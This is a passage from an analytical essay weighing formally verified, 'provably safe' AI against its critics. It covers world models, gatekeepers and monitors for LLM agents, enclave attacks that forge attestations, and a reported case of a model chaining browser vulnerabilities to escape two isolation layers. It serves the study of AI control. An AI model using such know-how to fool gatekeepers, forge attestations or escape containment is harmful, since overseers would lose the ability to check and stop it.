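Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, are more careful in their main definition. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model". The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, but no proof can establish that it does.

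They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything that humans might want, in every context |
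| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automatic fuzzing | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The highest level for world models suits only modest properties, even though it sounds unconditional. For example, "the program never sends more than 100 characters" can hold in every possible world, but whether a 100-character message harms anybody depends on who reads it and what they do next.

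Both papers mix the two kinds of wording:

| Proposal | Claim | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Violating a provable contract is "provably physically impossible" | None |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Ideally, the hardware is provably safe against "specified levels of attack" | The attack stays within the specified level |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | The AI system satisfies its specification | The world model is right |
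| Dalrymple and colleagues | DNA synthesisers could be built that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" | None |

Careful readers can infer the conditions that a guarantee leaves unstated, as physicists do with "unconditional security" in quantum cryptography, but policymakers who read that a machine provably cannot make a pathogen probably won't.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened so far. A system that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day, so being 99% sure of a safe day requires an ε of about 1 in 8.6 million.

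Nobody can measure such a small error rate for a model of human behaviour. The system's own choices also affect the rate. An AI that searches for the most effective action may favour actions whose effects the model gets wrong, because an error can make a harmful action look safe and useful.

### What the critics say

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He gives several reasons in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

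Verification tools cannot usefully handle even a small language model with a few billion parameters. Treating the parameters as real numbers would simplify the task but make the conclusions irrelevant, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 instead of 1.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He estimates that proving DNA safe for humans, which Tegmark and Omohundro suggest doing, would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

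Finally, he doubts that people will settle for AI that only writes verified software. He expects machine learning to remain better than explicit programs at some tasks. And anyone can turn a tool into an agent, a program that acts on its own, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and then taking it.

Other critics stress that proofs are about symbols. A proof about a Mars lander's software does not cover the atmosphere or the parachute. Proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating it in an entire human body, and nobody has the necessary model or measurements. These critics expect AI to help much more with finding proofs than with building models of biology or society. They also ask how a buyer can know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

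An older objection is that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who holds this view. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are extremely reliable in certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. The earlier cases support this answer. The blinded detectors and Rowhammer both involved effects that known physics allows but the modellers had left out. Such omissions are a much more likely cause of failure than a change in physical theory.

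### What the proponents reply

Proponents reply to the objection about neural networks that they mostly want to verify a gatekeeper, a small program between the AI and the world, rather than prove anything about the network's parameters. The AI can run any computation, but it has to submit each action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper checks the proof.

They similarly narrow the DNA example. A committee of biologists would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesis machine would have to make only those, so it would not need to judge whether an arbitrary sequence is safe. Checking a list is easy to specify and verify. But any mistake the committee makes about the biology becomes an error in the specification, and researchers have to wait for approval before they can make anything new. This proposal is much more feasible than the one Hatfield-Dodds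 criticises, but its guarantee is much weaker than the one Tegmark and Omohundro describe, in which design programs would produce only designs "provably safe for humans".

Proponents also point out that a world model can be vague and still support a proof, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. Suppose a controller must keep a tank at or below 100 °C. In the model, a minute of heating raises the temperature by an unspecified amount between 0 and 3 degrees, and the tank never gets hotter with the heater off. If the controller heats for a minute only when the tank is at 97 °C or below, the tank never exceeds 100 °C, whatever the exact rise.

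The same approach could cover people's behaviour, which Dalrymple and colleagues would represent as a set of possibilities instead of a prediction. It is difficult to make the set large enough to include what people really do, but small enough that the AI may still do something useful. For example, if the model allows that any message might lead somebody to do harm, an AI can be proved safe only if it sends no messages.

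The limit of 3 degrees is an assumption. If somebody insulates the tank, a minute of heating might add 3.5 degrees. Proponents would therefore have a monitor compare the measurements with the model while the system runs, and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two differ. If heating started at 97 °C, the monitor would detect the error only when the tank had reached 100.5 °C, so the proof needs a margin to cover the first time the model is wrong. The monitor also depends on its thermometer being accurate, much as Alice and Bob relied on an error rate that came from blinded detectors.

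A theorem of the form "if A, then P" guarantees P only when A holds, so checking A while the system runs is an obvious precaution. Few of the systems in the earlier cases had such a check. One critic finds monitoring sensible but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless, which is true only if the guarantee is unconditional.

Dalrymple and colleagues' more general answer to doubts about world models is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and theirs at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every action the AI might take. The AI's own knowledge may also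 be in a form that nobody can read or check.

Some proponents have since described verification more modestly, as one layer among several, each with weaknesses. They argue that a proof ensures a program meets its specification, so attackers can exploit only side channels and mistakes in the specification. This view fits the earlier cases much better than the claims from 2023, but it does not cover all of the cases. Of the 14 failures compared in the previous section, seven were in the attacker model or the specification. The others were in unverified code, hardware, a proof checker and an idealised hash function.

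The two sides are closer on feasibility than the titles of their papers and talks suggest. Proponents now say their methods suit power grids, supply chains and critical software, but not chatbots. Critics fairly object that the case for urgency usually rests on general-purpose AI, which these methods are least able to cover. A verified power grid would be valuable and would make some attacks by an AI harder, but it would not stop the AI from deceiving the people who run the grid.

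### Proofs about today's AI agents

Researchers have begun to build small versions of such gatekeepers for agents based on language models. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes one in which the agent can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of actions, such as sending a payment with a stated amount and recipient, and verified code checks each action against a safety rule. The guarantee doesn't depend on the language model's goals or how it works.

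The stated limits of this guarantee resemble those of seL4. It holds only if every effect the agent can have passes through the checked boundary, so the paper recommends combining the guarantee with a sandbox and a manual review of the small piece of code at the boundary. The theorem is about an abstract description of the system, not the Python program that runs. The safety rule can refer only to actions, their arguments and the state of the system, so it can forbid payments above $1,000, for example, but not misleading letters to customers.

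*Containment Verification* also reports a way for the method to fail without warning. If part of the safety rule is vacuous, meaning it holds whatever the agent does, the verifier accepts the proof and the method's three additional checks pass, but nothing monitors the agent's actions. Lipton's colleague made the same mistake with his formula for an operating system. The paper proposes another check to detect vacuous parts of a rule.

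*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that tools for translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. A proof against a specification with the wrong meaning can create false confidence. For now, this supports the critics' suspicion that AI will speed up proofs before it improves specifications.

Blocking dangerous actions also has a downside, which the survey calls the verifier tax. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. For example, an agent moving a passenger to another flight could cancel the old ticket before the gatekeeper blocks the new booking for breaking a rule. The passenger would then have no flight, even though every completed action was permitted. According to the survey, only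 runtime monitoring is in demonstrated production use, and it checks just one or a few steps ahead. No method in the survey is at once sound, complete, scalable, grounded in the real meaning of the task and harmless to the agent's usefulness.

### Where the comparison favours the critics

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a more intelligent attacker cannot make a true theorem false, which gives proofs a real advantage over defences that an attacker could outthink. But intelligence does help an attacker find a false assumption, as the AI-assisted discoveries of bugs in Lean's kernel showed. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that the company's model Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities in a web browser to escape two layers of isolation. An attacker with this ability can also combine several harmless-looking gaps between a proof's model of a machine and the machine itself.

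Models of systems such as a DNA laboratory or an electricity market would have to be less exact than those in the earlier cases, because these systems have no manual as precise as a processor's. Processor manuals run to thousands of pages, and designers want processors to behave predictably, but the models behind seL4 and CompCert still got some instructions wrong.

A third difference is that the systems in the earlier cases could be repaired. Manufacturers patched Wi-Fi devices after KRACK, and the SSH developers changed their key exchange after Terrapin. The weakness behind Terrapin had been in OpenSSH for about ten years before anybody published an attack, and for much of that time the published proofs seemed to rule such an attack out. If the first successful attack on an AI's safeguards leads to a permanent loss of control, nobody will be able to correct the proof and repair the system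 afterwards. The record of verified software is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because much of its quality comes from repairs after failures.

The proposed scheme would provide several chances to stop some attacks. In the virus example, the attackers must get past four checks. If each check fails with a probability of 10% and the failures are independent, all four fail once in 10,000 attempts. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want a global industry standard for the hardware. If all four devices use the same proof checker and chip design, one flaw may defeat them all, and the probability that all four fail could be close to 10%. Different designs would help, though separately written checkers can still fail together, as Lean's kernel and nanoda did.

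### Where it favours the proponents

The proved parts of the earlier systems held up very well in the tests of CompCert with Csmith and in Fonseca and colleagues' study of distributed systems. If AI systems run on ordinary software, an attacker has millions of lines of code to search for bugs. A proof can reduce this to a few thousand lines and a list of assumptions.

Such a list can also get shorter, as it did when the developers of CompCert and seL4 extended their proofs. An AI gatekeeper has a further advantage over SSH or C, because its designers can choose what it has to do and leave out, from the start, optional features and old formats that would make the proof harder.

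The strongest practical argument against seeking such guarantees used to be the labour involved, since experts spent years verifying seL4 and CompCert. AI has weakened that argument, as lean-zip and Verified Garbage show. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI provers on mathematics and computer science alone, so that they learn little about the outside world and can affect it only by adding theorems to a library. This would make the provers less dangerous, but it would not help with world models, which require the knowledge that the provers lack.

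The alternative to a proof is usually testing, which has a poor record against determined users. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within ten years when built in the 1870s. After engineers developed a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of mathematical models, but bridge builders also learned from the collapses, and they did not have to design against people searching for weak points, as AI developers do.

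### Secure enclaves in the hands of their owners

Everything in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme depends on hardware that enforces the rules. They mention Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's SGX as existing steps towards it. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that is supposed to keep its data safe even from the machine's own operating system. SGX encrypts the enclave's memory and can sign an attestation, a statement of which program is running inside. A regulator could use attestations to check remotely that a data centre runs only approved programs. Proponents suggest similar cryptographic methods to show that a machine is the one a proof describes.

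In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on enclaves in server processors. In each, an attacker with physical access places a small device between the processor and its memory. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the others about $1,000 or less. Battering RAM redirects the processor's memory accesses. WireTap and TEE.fail observe the encrypted data, and the researchers used them to extract keys for signing attestations. With such a key, a data centre operator could claim to be running an approved program inside an enclave while running something else.

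Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. This is a stated assumption, like those on seL4's list, and it is reasonable for a company that wants protection from hackers on the internet. It does not suit the control of AI, because the party a regulator would most want to check is the owner of the data centre, who can open the machines at any time and for whom $1,000 is a trivial sum.

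Tegmark and Omohundro ask for hardware with formal models and proofs, which these enclaves do not have, so the attacks do not refute their proposal. They want sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's keys, and ideally a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. They concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that a device that disables itself gives attackers an easy way to shut it down. The attacks of 2025 show that current products are far from this goal. Designers would also have to extend the protection to the connection between processor and memory, or encrypt the memory in a way that hides repeated values and detects substitutions.

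### A flaw in a root of trust

A bug in the hardware's own software can make physical access unnecessary for an attack. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that starts first and checks that the software loaded after it is genuine. Anthropic reported that its AI models found a flaw in Caliptra's process for updating firmware, the software built into a device. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the flaw could have allowed the root of trust to run unverified firmware. The flaw had been patched by the time Anthropic published its report.

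The finding is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to rely on provably compliant hardware, because the main purpose of such hardware is to refuse unverified code. But it also supports the use of proofs. "Never run firmware that has not passed the check" is a short, clear specification, and an attempt to prove that the whole update process met it would have exposed the mistake or failed.

The same tests found more than 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks whether a user's program can safely run inside the kernel. Necula tried his first proofs on similar programs. The eBPF verifier has to establish safety without being given a proof, so it must be larger and more complicated than a checker for finished proofs. Its bugs are therefore weaker evidence against proof-carrying code than the bugs in Lean's kernel. They still show how hard it is to build a safety check that people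 can both use and trust.

Anthropic also tested how well its models find logic bugs, using 21 known bugs in four open-source projects. Without being told which rule the code was supposed to follow, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the code and eight by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. When given the rules, it found 20 by reviewing the code and all 21 by arguing informally. Fuzzing with the model's help found none without the rules and one with them.

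These figures suggest that writing down assumptions and requirements has become more valuable, because an AI can now check code against them cheaply. Attackers can use the same list, so publishing it helps whoever searches first. Developers can search before release, an advantage the designers of SSH and Wi-Fi did not have. But developers have to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one or a few.

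Newer models also do better. Reviewing code without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since the later models recalled most of the bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. But the models also improved on the nine bugs that none of them recalled, finding zero, one and five respectively. Even the best model missed four of those nine. If an audit misses many bugs, a better model could find them a year later, and an attacker may be the one running it.

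AI audits may also be least useful where the proposals depend on them most. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably worst on industrial control systems, medical devices and older embedded systems. DNA synthesis machines and factory controllers are in the second group. An attacker who knows such a machine well can make up for what the model lacks. The manufacturer could do the same, but only by paying experts to examine a product that few outsiders see.
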